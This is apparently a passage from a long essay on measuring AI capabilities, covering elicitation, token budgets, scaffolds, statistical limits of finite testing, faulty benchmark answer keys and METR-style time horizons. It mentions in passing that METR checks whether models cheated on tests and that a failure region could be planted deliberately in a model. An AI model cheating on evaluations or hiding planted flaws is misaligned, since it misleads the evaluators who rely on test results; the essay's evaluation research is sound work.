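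Barnes suggested that a better prompt reveals something about the model if it gives no further information about the task, so that it wouldn't help a human do better. Recasting a question as a text to complete passes this test, while stating the total in an addition problem fails it. "Write out the carries" is harder to classify because it would hardly help an accountant but might help a child who is still learning to add, so the test depends on which human we imagine.

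A commenter on the post objected to the second condition, arguing that an observer who sees only the model's answers can never know that Y requires X, because the model may reach Y by another route. For example, a model that has memorised three-digit totals doesn't need to add single digits. Barnes agreed that the condition needs assumptions about what happens inside the model. The commenter also thought that wherever the second condition worked, prompting or light training would bring out X directly, so the first condition would be enough. Barnes disagreed, because a model might use knowledge when making plans but be unable to report it, much as people have subconscious knowledge they cannot put into words. The commenter answered that doing arithmetic and outputting arithmetic are then different tasks. That seems right for the threshold definition, which is based on outputs, but anyone worried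 about what a model might do with the knowledge would still want to know that it is there.

### Which failures to forgive

Evaluators have to decide such cases without a theory. In 2024 METR published guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, without requiring the evaluator to carry out all of that improvement. The evaluator first gives the model basic training and good tools, then works on a development set of tasks, and finally runs a separate test set. METR sorts the remaining failures into three groups:

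| | What it is | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious bottleneck | An easily fixed fault that doesn't reflect the model's ability | A bug cuts off the task's instructions | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real bottleneck | A failure with no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Let the failure stand, after trying to fix such failures on the development set |
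| Trade-off | A failure that is easy to fix here, but whose fix may do harm on other tasks | The model checks every step and runs out of budget | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development set and let what remains stand |

METR counts ethical refusals as spurious failures because a little further training would probably remove them. A failure caused by a missing fact, such as today's date, is also spurious if the evaluator could fix it by adding the same text to every prompt. If each task would need its own hint, the failure is real. This is close to requiring one fix, b, for the whole family of tasks. The two formulas disagree on trade-offs, where each task has an easy fix but no single fix works for all of them. METR allows evaluators to count these failures as either spurious or real.

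If adding "remember to carry" to every prompt fixes the model that drops every carry, the failure was spurious. If no instruction or reasonable training helps, the failure is real. If the instruction makes the model carry where it shouldn't, the failure is a trade-off. The classification depends partly on what the evaluator thinks of trying, so one team may classify a failure as real and a more inventive team may classify it as spurious. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and suggests that a second team try to improve them. It called the guidelines informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation with them or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as expected.

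METR's current practice keeps the main parts of this procedure. According to the May 2026 version of its time horizons page, METR first elicits a model's abilities on a small development set, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures. It then runs the larger test set and checks whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks. But outsiders cannot check everything themselves. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation.

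### Does reinforcement learning add skills?

Researchers disagree about whether *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* teaches a model new capabilities or only elicits ones it already has. In this training, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and successful lines of reasoning are made more likely. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* describes two camps. One holds that the method only brings out what the model could already do, since a model gets no reward for a solution it never produces. Researchers in this camp have found that trained models often do better than the original on the first attempt but worse when both get many attempts. The other camp reports gains even with many attempts and concludes that models learn to combine skills in new ways.

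Training can raise some success probabilities and lower others, which would explain the first camp's finding. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of two tasks, and training raises one chance to 100% and lowers the other to zero. Its average chance of solving a task rises from 30% to 50% if it gets one attempt, but falls from over 99% to 50% if it gets 20.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* takes the second side and defines its terms by success rates. A task is in the *null set* if the model fails all 128 attempts, which suggests a success probability below about 0.023. It is in the *feasible set* if the probability is at least 0.125, enough to expect one success in eight attempts. The researchers trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on single operations in four algebraic systems, including disguised arithmetic and the moves of a Rubik's Cube. They then tested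 them on problems that chain two to five operations. About 22.6% of the problems that had been in the null set became feasible, with an average success rate of 60%.

This happens because small improvements multiply. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.3 completes five steps with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.0024. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the probability of completing all five rises to 0.168, just inside the feasible set. In the experiment, the product of the success rates on the steps correlated strongly with success on the whole problem, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

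The experiment shows that practising single steps can make a model succeed at long calculations. Whether the resulting ability is new depends on how many attempts are allowed, so the two camps could disagree about this even if they agreed on every success rate. With a success probability of 0.0024, the untrained model has a 91% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. It therefore already qualifies at ρ = 0.9 if a user can make that many attempts and check each answer. If the user can make only eight, the model gained the ability in training.

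Training can also weaken abilities a model already has. After training, the Llama and Gemma models did worse at some single operations that they had handled well before. So if a tester trains a model to bring out one skill and the trained model fails at another, the original model might still have that other skill.

### How large the gaps are

Measured differences between ordinary and well-elicited performance range from almost nothing to tens of percentage points. McFadyen and colleagues compared the token budgets that published evaluations typically use with much larger ones. The gains are averages across six models:

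| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems. The usual budgets on the two software benchmarks are already large, so budget may still matter there despite the small gains. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of these researchers work, started from a lower baseline and reported a rise of about 25% on the same two benchmarks between one million and ten million tokens. So the size of an elicitation gap depends on what counts as ordinary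 effort.

AISI also measured *time horizons* for hacking tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds with a stated probability, here 80%. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimate for the best current models from roughly two hours to 14. The trend across the past year's models also became about 60% steeper, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. AISI concludes that capability is a curve over computing budget rather than a single score. This supports the view that claims about ability should state their conditions, at least for long tasks, where a low budget may stop a model before it finishes.

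Scaffolds can matter as much. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 general-assistant questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The simplest scaffold lets the model alternate between reasoning and acting, while the other two make it write a plan first. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, or 14 points higher if runs spoiled by a software defect are counted as failures rather than excluded. Opus did worst with the simplest scaffold, which also had a different set of tools, so the tools may explain some of the gap. For GPT-5.5 the gap was only 6 points.

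Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this. He also cites an earlier comparison by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a software benchmark with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort.

More engineering does not always help, though. In February 2026, METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and OpenAI's current coding agent, also called Codex, which their developers had optimised for their own models. Neither product did significantly better. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code in 50.7% of the resampled datasets, about the rate expected by chance, and quadrupling its token budget barely changed the result. METR suggests that this is partly because people normally supervise these products, whereas in its tests the agent works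 unsupervised. About two weeks earlier, METR (2026) had reported that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with its old testing software than with the software that replaced it, but that the difference almost disappeared on a newer set of tasks.

The best prompt also changes from model to model. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared three prompts on 100 problems. A prompt with strict constraints raised GPT-4o's score from 88% to 97%. GPT-5 scored 97% with a plain question, gained nothing from the constraints, and reached 99% with a simple request to reason step by step. On the full benchmark, GPT-5 scored 2.36 points lower with the constraints than with the simple request. A tester who reuses the best prompt for an older model may therefore underestimate a new one. GPT-5's smaller gain from prompting is less informative, because a model that starts at 97% has little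 room to improve.

### Capability as an upper bound

People who assess risks can't wait until somebody has found the best prompt, so Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability practically, as a number that a capability evaluation produces. The number is an upper bound on the score that particular models will achieve on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. For example, a capability of 5% could mean that a model will break into no more than 5% of the systems it attacks in that deployment.

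This definition reverses the usual burden of proof. An evaluator can show that a model can add by finding one set of conditions under which it does. To support an upper bound of 5%, the evaluator needs reason to believe that nobody in the deployment will find conditions under which the model does better. A failed search for such conditions is evidence for the bound only if it was at least as good as the searches that users will make. Any overestimate also satisfies the definition, even 100%, so the evaluator has to look for the lowest bound that the evidence supports.

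The definition also makes the permitted conditions depend on what people in the deployment can do. The same weights can have a low capability behind a chat window that limits each user to a few attempts, and a much higher one after someone publishes them, because anyone can then train them further and run them as often as they can afford.

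## How much can a finite test show about a whole family of tasks?

Even after people agree on the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts, a tester can run only some of the tasks in a large family. A tester could give a model all 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, but there are 810 billion sums of two six-digit numbers. A sample can support a claim about most of the tasks, but usually not a claim about all of them.

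### A random sample of sums

Suppose a tester draws n sums at random, with the probabilities in μ, and gives the model one attempt at each. The share it gets right is an estimate of its mean success probability, m. *Hoeffding's inequality*, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often this estimate is far off:

chance of missing m by ε or more ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For a margin of five percentage points (ε = 0.05), the right-hand side falls below 5% when n reaches 738. The formula does not include the size of the family or anything about how the model works. So 738 sums are enough for three-digit numbers, six-digit numbers, or an infinite family for which μ is defined.

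Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and requires more sums than the usual bell-curve approximation, which requires only 385. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which uses the inequality to certify failure rates for regulators, warns that such conservative estimates could lead developers to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough.

A run without failures supports a tighter conclusion. If the model fails 1% of the time, it has a 4.9% chance of getting 300 random sums right in a row. A tester who sees 300 successes can therefore put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. According to *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), 299 successes are just enough, but a tester allowing for one failure needs 473 trials. Ruling out rarer failures takes far larger samples. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates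 that a model which produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 73.1% chance of producing none on a benchmark of 313 prompts.

The same arithmetic applies to claims that a model lacks an ability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, observe that evaluators readily show that a model can do something but rarely offer statistical evidence that it can't. They test the negative claim by asking whether the success rate is below a stated threshold. After 300 attempts with no success, a tester can say that the rate is below about 1% under the conditions tested. An attacker who can make hundreds of attempts could still succeed.

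Many published benchmarks are too small for the comparisons people make with them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models score around 50% and the analysis ignores that they answered the same questions, their scores must differ by 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over repeated attempts reduces the required difference to between two and four points.

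### One attempt or several

If a model attempts each task only once, a tester can learn its mean success probability but nothing else about how those probabilities are distributed across tasks. Adding more tasks, each attempted once, won't distinguish a model that always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest from one that has an 80% chance of solving each task. The mean alone is therefore often not enough to determine whether a model has the threshold capability.

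A nearly flawless model is an exception, because a high enough mean success rate guarantees that a large share of sums qualify. For ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, it is enough to show that the model fails at most 0.5% of the time, and 598 successes in a row show this. But a model with a 95% chance of getting each sum right also has this threshold capability, and it would fail about 30 of the 598. To certify that model, the tester has to repeat each sum.

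Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, worked out how much repetition reveals. They considered a large number of coins, each with its own unknown bias, and asked how well a few tosses of each coin reveal the spread of the biases. A task's success probability plays the part of a bias. With r attempts per task, the results depend only on the averages of p(t), p(t)² and so on up to p(t)^r. Two attempts distinguish the pair of models just described, since one succeeds twice in a row on 80% of tasks and the other on 64%. But two attempts would not distinguish the following models:

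| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Success probabilities | 1 on half the tasks, 0.6 on the others | 0.85 on 16 tasks out of 17, 0 on the other |
| Right on one attempt | 80% | 80% |
| Right on both of two attempts | 68% | 68% |
| Right on all of three attempts | 60.8% | 57.8% |
| Qualifying share at ρ = 0.9 | 50% | 0% |

A third attempt separates C from D, but other pairs of models would agree on three attempts and differ on four. Tian and colleagues measure the error of an estimate, which here is the area between the true and estimated plots of the qualifying share against ρ. They prove that, for the least favourable families, no method can bring the expected error below 1/(4r), where r is the number of attempts per task, however many tasks the tester samples. For five attempts per task, that limit is 0.05.

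It is especially hard to tell whether a model meets a particular threshold ρ when many of its success probabilities are close to ρ. Distinguishing a 95% chance of success from a 90% chance on one sum, with a 5% risk of error either way, takes roughly 300 attempts at that sum. A practical test should therefore leave a margin around ρ, for instance by passing models that are clearly above 95%, failing those clearly below 90%, and giving no verdict in between.

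Repeating tasks is a poor way to improve an estimate of the mean, however. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the variance of the estimated mean into two parts. For n tasks with r attempts each, it is

v/n + w/(nr)

where v is the variance of p(t) across tasks and w is the average of p(t)(1 − p(t)), which reflects luck within a task. More attempts shrink only the second part. In their simulated example, with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error was 0.073. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, which makes the result look almost three times as precise as it is.

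Both kinds of variation are large in practice. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and found that a score from a single run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt 87 long professional tasks five times each. It passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. About 78% of the variation in its scores was between tasks, so its results were closer to always solving some tasks and never solving others than to being equally unreliable on all of them.

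Even the 12 perfect records are weak evidence about any single task, because a task with an 80% chance of success on each attempt has a 33% chance of five successes in a row. When Sediqin and colleagues repeated the exercise on 50 of the 87 tasks, results for 46% of those 50 varied between pass, partial and fail across the five attempts, compared with 25% of all 87 in the earlier round.

### Several distributions at once

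A supplier of tills may want to know how a model will do in many shops, each with its own mix of sums. Wu and colleagues calculated how much testing this requires. The tester knows k distributions, μ₁ to μₖ, and wants to estimate the model's error rate under every one of them to within ε. The chance that any of the k estimates is off by more than ε must be at most α.

If the distributions have no tasks in common, the tester can do little better than test each one separately, and the number of attempts grows in proportion to k/ε². The proof uses k questions, one for each distribution, and a model whose error rate on each question is set by a coin toss to slightly above or slightly below one half. Answers to one question give no information about the others, and it takes on the order of 1/ε² attempts to tell whether the error rate on a question is above or below one half. Estimating only the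 worst of the k error rates takes no fewer attempts, since any of them could be the worst.

When the distributions overlap, one answer can count towards several estimates. The tester draws every question from a single sampling distribution ν (nu), and the following quantity measures how badly ν represents μᵢ:

χ²(μᵢ‖ν) = the average, over tasks drawn from ν, of (μᵢ(t)/ν(t) − 1)²

It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and large if μᵢ gives a lot of weight to tasks that ν rarely produces. The *χ²-radius*, V, is the largest of these k numbers when the tester has chosen ν to make that largest number as small as possible. For k identical distributions V is 0, and for k distributions without any overlap it is k − 1. We can therefore think of 1 + V as the effective number of separate distributions. Wu and colleagues prove that the tester needs at most on the order of

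(1 + V) log(k/α)/ε²

attempts. Their protocol has four steps:

1. Choose a ν that comes close to achieving the radius.
2. Draw questions from ν, put each to the model, and record whether the answer is wrong.
3. For each μᵢ, multiply every result by μᵢ(t)/ν(t), so that tasks which ν produces too often for that distribution count less and tasks it produces too rarely count more. This is *importance weighting*, and it makes the average correct in expectation.
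4. Split the weighted results into blocks, average each block, and take the median of the averages, so that a few heavily weighted answers can't distort the estimate.

Suppose there are 1,000 shops, whose bills mix the same short and long sums in different proportions, with short sums making up between 20% and 80%. If ν draws short and long sums equally often, V is at most 0.36 however many shops there are. No weight exceeds 1.6, so a plain average is safe and Hoeffding's inequality applies. About 5,400 sums are enough to estimate the error rate in all 1,000 shops to within five points, with 95% confidence for the whole list. Testing each shop separately to the same standard would take about 2.1 million. With only two shops, though, sharing the answers would cost slightly more than testing them separately. (Here the tester could do better still by measuring short and long sums separately,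 but importance weighting also works for mixtures that don't divide so neatly.)

According to a second theorem, the tester cannot do much better than this bound. Anyone who draws questions independently from a fixed ν needs at least on the order of (1 + V)/ε² attempts, provided that no ratio μᵢ(t)/ν(t) exceeds a constant times S/ε. Here S is 1 plus the largest χ² value for that ν. A similar result covers testers who choose each question after seeing the previous answers, with a similar condition on the questions they end up asking.

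The condition is there because χ² can exaggerate the difficulty. Suppose μᵢ gives a weight of 0.5% to a group of tasks, ν gives the same group a weight of only one in eight million, and the two otherwise agree. Then χ² is about 200, even though the group can change the error rate by at most half a percentage point. A tester who accepts a margin of five percentage points could ignore the group. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the condition can be dropped or whether another measure of overlap would fit better.

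Some collections of k distributions require on the order of log(k)/ε² attempts even when V is at most 1, so the logarithm of k in the first bound can't be removed in general. If there are infinitely many distributions, the tester can pick a finite set such that every distribution is within ε/2 of a member in total variation, and test those members. The number of attempts needed depends on how many members the set has and how much they overlap.

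### Counting every failure

All these guarantees concern averages, and a rare failure barely changes an average. Wu and colleagues also ask whether a tester can count the inputs on which a model fails, and their answer is mostly no.

Each input is a string of L bits, so there are 2^L inputs. The model either fails or succeeds on each, without randomness, and the tester may query any inputs in any order. Suppose the tester makes N queries and wants a count that is off by at most M. If

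N(2M + 1) ≤ 2^(L−2)

then no method gives every model at least a two-in-three chance of an accurate count.

The proof compares a model that never fails with one that fails on 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, starting at a random point. N queries have at most a one-in-four chance of hitting that interval. If they miss it, the tester sees only successes and must report the same number of failures for both models. No number is within M of both 0 and 2M + 1, so the tester is wrong about at least one of them. If each model is equally likely, the chance of error is at least 3/8, which is above the permitted one third.

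Two numbers of up to about a million each fit in 40 bits, so the family of sums of two such numbers has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, inputs. With M = 1,000, the condition holds for any N up to about 137 million, so a tester who has given a model 137 million sums and seen no mistakes still cannot guarantee a count of the model's errors that is accurate to within 1,000. For an exact count (M = 0), even 275 billion queries, a quarter of the family, would not be enough.

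The same 137 million successes would be excellent evidence about most of the sums. If the tester chose the test sums at random, the failure rate is below about 2.2 in 100 million with 95% confidence, which means fewer than about 24,000 failures among the 1.1 trillion sums. This would establish the threshold capability beyond reasonable doubt for any ordinary δ, but not for δ = 0, which requires success on all the sums.

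Most real models probably don't have errors only in a randomly placed interval, but a model that does needs just two comparisons, "at least a" and "at most b", which a very small circuit can make. Assuming that a model is simple is therefore not enough to rule out this kind of flaw, and someone could plant one deliberately. The proof covers *Boolean circuits*, which are networks of elementary logical operations. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but do not prove them.

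### What knowing the structure is worth

Wu and colleagues describe a kind of model for which a few tests can practically establish that it never fails. A *parity function* looks at a fixed selection of the input bits and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Suppose the tester knows that the model's failures follow some parity function, with 1 meaning failure, but not which bits the function looks at. The model never fails if the function looks at no bits, and fails on exactly half of all inputs if it looks at any. A model that fails on half of all inputs would pass 20 random tests only about once in a million times, so 20 successes are practically enough to rule it out. Without knowing the structure of the failures, the tester could not rule out failure even after 137 million successes.

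The tests are so informative because the tester has already ruled out every model that fails rarely. Similarly, if we knew that a model either adds correctly or drops every carry, one sum with a carry would show which it does. But we would have to learn that from something other than the test results. The designer of a pocket calculator knows it from having chosen the circuit. For a language model, a tester would need evidence about how the network computes its totals, which even a long record of right answers does not provide by itself.

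The theorem about counting failures applies to testers who see only a model's inputs and outputs. A tester who can inspect the weights may in principle do better. *Bounding the Black Box* contrasts its statistical guarantees with formal verification, in which a solver proves that a network has a property instead of estimating how often the property holds.

Wu and colleagues also assume that the tester knows the whole task family, including each distribution in it. That is realistic for three-digit sums but much less so for "requests that customers will make next year", where the tester has a sample of past requests and has to guess how the mix will change. Milletarì and Kundu point out that no number of repeated attempts can correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks.

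### When the answer key is wrong

The theorems assume that the judge's verdict is correct, but the answer keys of real benchmarks contain many mistakes. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues rechecked samples from 15 popular benchmarks. They found faults in about 5% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in up to 30% of the examples from reading comprehension benchmarks. In one question, you have 14 bags of cookies and are asked how many bags you have, but the key gives 2. In most of the 15 benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures were due to faulty questions or labels.

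The true numbers may be higher, because Vendrow and colleagues inspected a question only if at least one of several models disagreed with the key. They would have missed any error in the key that every model also made. Cleaning the data also exposed real model failures that people had attributed to bad labels. On most of the corrected benchmarks, no model available in early 2025 answered every question correctly.

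Newer and harder benchmarks have the same problem. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI agent to check 168 benchmarks and found critical faults in more than a quarter of the tasks, including ambiguous instructions and wrong answers. Removing the faulty tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed the ranking of models. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath, a benchmark that expert mathematicians had written and vetted. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

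Programs that mark answers automatically can also go wrong. Sediqin and colleagues reran the benchmark's marking programs on the saved work of five models, each with 15 to 24 recorded passes. Two to nine of each model's passes came out as failures, and one or two recorded failures came out as passes.

These errors do the most damage to claims of near-perfection. Let a be the chance that the judge rejects a right answer and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the true failure rate is f, the tester observes a failure rate of

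f(1 − b) + (1 − f)a

If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of right answers, a perfect adder appears to fail 5% of the time and has practically no chance of 300 recorded successes in a row. Accepting wrong answers weakens the test much less. If the judge accepts 10% of them, 300 recorded successes in a row still put the true failure rate below about 1.1%.

A tester who knows a and b can solve the formula for f. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops a related test, which compares the failure rate reported by an imperfect AI judge with an adjusted threshold. But if the tester knows a only to within one percentage point, the true failure rate remains uncertain by about a point, however many tasks the model attempts. Showing that a model fails less than 1% of the time then requires a better answer key.

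## Why does the definition not say which tasks will be hard?

With δ at 0.2, a model that always solves 80 of 100 equally weighted tasks and always fails the other 20 has the threshold capability, whichever 20 it fails. There are about 5 × 10^20 ways to pick 20 tasks out of 100, and someone who knows only that a model passed has no reason to think one of these sets of failures is more likely than another.

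The definition does not say which tasks will be hard because its verdict depends only on the share of tasks, weighted by μ, where p(t) is at least ρ. A tester can estimate that share, with some sampling error, by drawing tasks at random, without understanding them. For example, a clerk who cannot add could test a model on three-digit sums with an answer key. But to predict the model's result on the next sum, the clerk would need a rule that estimates the chance of success from something known about the sum in advance.

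For the model that drops every carry, the rule "right if no column adds up to ten or more" predicts all 810,000 results. A random sample shows that the model gets about 13% of sums right. The sample also contains the evidence for the rule, since every failure in it involves a carry, but somebody has to think of looking at carries.

A defender of the definition could predict every result by splitting the family in two and reporting a qualifying share of 100% for sums without a carry and 0% for the rest. This split requires already knowing that the result depends on whether the sum has a carry, and for most tasks that people give to language models, nobody knows how to make such a split.

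### One forecast for every task

The *Brier score* is a common measure of how good a set of probability forecasts is. It averages the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. Suppose a model solves 80% of tasks and a forecaster says 0.8 for every one of them. The squared error is 0.04 for each success and 0.64 for each failure, so the score is

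0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

This forecaster is perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that outcomes with a forecast of 0.8 happen 80% of the time. But its forecasts are all the same, so they are no help in deciding which tasks to give the model.

The 0.16 is also the variance of the outcomes, m(1 − m), where m is the mean success probability. Let x stand for whatever the forecaster knows about a task in advance, and q(x) for the average success probability of all tasks with those properties. The variance then has three parts:

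m(1 − m) = variance of q(x) + average of (p(t) − q(x))² + average of p(t)(1 − p(t))

The known properties explain the first part. The second part comes from differences between tasks that those properties miss, and the third comes from chance in the outcome of a given task. Predicting q(x) for each task removes the first part from the Brier score but leaves the other two.

For example, suppose three quarters of the tasks are short, and the model solves 95% of the short tasks and 35% of the long ones. The mean is still 0.8. A forecaster who predicts 0.95 for short tasks and 0.35 for long ones scores 0.0925 instead of 0.16, so length explains about 42% of the variance.

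The model determines how much of the remaining 0.0925 a better forecaster could remove. If the model always solves some tasks and never solves others, there is no luck, and a complete rule would bring the score down to zero. If it has an 80% chance on every task, luck accounts for the whole 0.16 and no knowledge of the tasks can help. The second part of the variance is also only an upper limit on what further properties could explain, because a model may reliably fail certain tasks for reasons that nobody can see by looking at the tasks.

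### Difficulties that come from results

Designers of examinations have long had a way to put a number on how hard a question is. *Item response theory* assigns an ability to each person and a difficulty to each question, and researchers now apply it to models and tasks. In its simplest version, the *Rasch model*,

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This is a logistic function, which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of success on a task of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. The chance depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves it unchanged.

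A common extension multiplies the gap by a *discrimination*, a number for how sharply a task separates stronger models from weaker ones. With a discrimination of 2, the same model would have an 88% chance at difficulty 0 and a 12% chance at difficulty 2.

Researchers make a table of results, with a row for each task and a column for each model, and look for the model abilities and task difficulties that best account for the results. The table can have many gaps. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) had results for only 51% of the pairs of models and tasks in *BRIDGE* and considered that enough for stable estimates.

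These difficulties help predict how a new model will do on old tasks. Suppose models with an ability of 0 solve a task 27% of the time, which gives the task a difficulty of 1. If a new model's results on a few dozen other tasks suggest an ability of 3, the formula predicts that it will solve this task 88% of the time.

A new task has no row in the table, so the definition gives it no difficulty. A task that many models have attempted may also lack a usable estimate if none of them solved it. Liu and colleagues excluded all such tasks from their analysis of one cybersecurity benchmark because the difficulty estimates for them are unreliable. When every model fails a task, the results show that it is too hard for those models but not by how much, and forecasters often most want to know about these tasks. Difficulty also can't explain why a model failed if it was calculated from the failures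 themselves.

The theory also assumes that a single list of difficulties suits every model. One model may drop carries while another misreads the digit 7. The first will get 171 + 212 right and 189 + 256 wrong, and the second will do the reverse, so neither sum is harder for both models.

### Human time as a difficulty known in advance

If difficulty is to help with new tasks, it has to come from a *task property*, something people can find out before any model attempts the task. The best-known candidate is the time a skilled person needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used it to calculate the time horizons that METR publishes. Their method has three steps:

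1. People with relevant skills attempt each task. Its length, t, is the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
2. Each run by a model counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the model has to reach a level chosen to represent human performance.
3. For each model, a logistic curve relates success to length:

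chance of success = 1/(1 + e^−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

The fit sets h and β. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With h at two hours and β at 1, the model has a 73% chance on a one-hour task and a 27% chance on a four-hour task, because each doubling of length adds one unit of difficulty. Its 80% horizon is 46 minutes. Kwa and colleagues point out that this closely resembles item response theory, except that the difficulties come from how long humans take, rather than from models' results.

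Good timings are hard to get. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that about four people typically attempted each of METR's 228 tasks, but 29% of the tasks had no valid timing, so METR relied on an expert's value for those. The times also depend on who is working. METR compares its timed workers to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, and thinks its figures probably overstate how long the same work takes a professional in their own job.

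The tasks have also been getting too easy for the newest models. METR enlarged the collection in January 2026, but it still had relatively few tasks that those models could not do. In March, METR (2026) warned that results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR's page carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

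Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new collection includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and the exponential trend continues, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In 2025 METR estimated the doubling time at about seven months.

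### From results back to hours

Because timing people is slow and expensive, Liu and colleagues tried to infer the times from models' results. They fitted one item response model, with a discrimination for each task, to results from several benchmarks. Using 170 METR tasks with known human times, they then fitted a straight line relating a task's difficulty to the logarithm of its time. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as many minutes. They used this line to estimate human times for tasks that nobody had timed, including software repairs, machine learning competitions and office work. The resulting time horizons doubled about every six months.

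The line fitted well, with difficulty accounting for 81% of the variance in the logarithm of human time (an R² of 0.81). But METR's tasks range from a few seconds to many hours, and even a rough relation produces a high R² over such a wide range. Suppose one standard deviation of the times is a factor of ten. An R² of 0.81 then leaves a typical error of a factor of about 2.7, so a task predicted to take two hours could easily take 45 minutes or five and a half hours. The line is therefore little help in choosing between two tasks that would each take about an afternoon.

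BRIDGE also works in the opposite direction from a forecast, using how models did on a task to estimate how long it would take a person. This can save the cost of a human study and put scores from different benchmarks into a familiar unit, time. It cannot predict that a new task will be hard, because models have to attempt the task before BRIDGE can estimate its difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the relation is a straight line by reanalysing METR's data on 26 AI systems with a flexible curve instead. The curve is nearly flat for tasks that take a person between two and 30 minutes, and close to straight elsewhere. A 25-minute task is therefore hardly more difficult for a model than a five-minute one, and raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

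The flexible curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian tried. Most of the improvement was for systems of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons fell inside the flat stretch. For the strongest systems, the two methods gave nearly the same horizons, so the correction hardly affects recent results, but it does undermine extrapolation. Their data included tasks of up to about 30 hours, and they see no reason in principle why longer tasks should continue the same line. There could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, between a week and a month.

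### Clean and fuzzy two-hour tasks

A task property must meet four conditions to be useful for forecasting. It should be *measurable*, so that people can find its value before models can do the task. It should be *interpretable*, so that they can estimate its value for work outside the benchmark. Its trend should be *stable*, or extrapolating it is pointless. And it should be *sufficient*, or nearly so, capturing enough of what makes a task hard that other facts about the task add little to the prediction.

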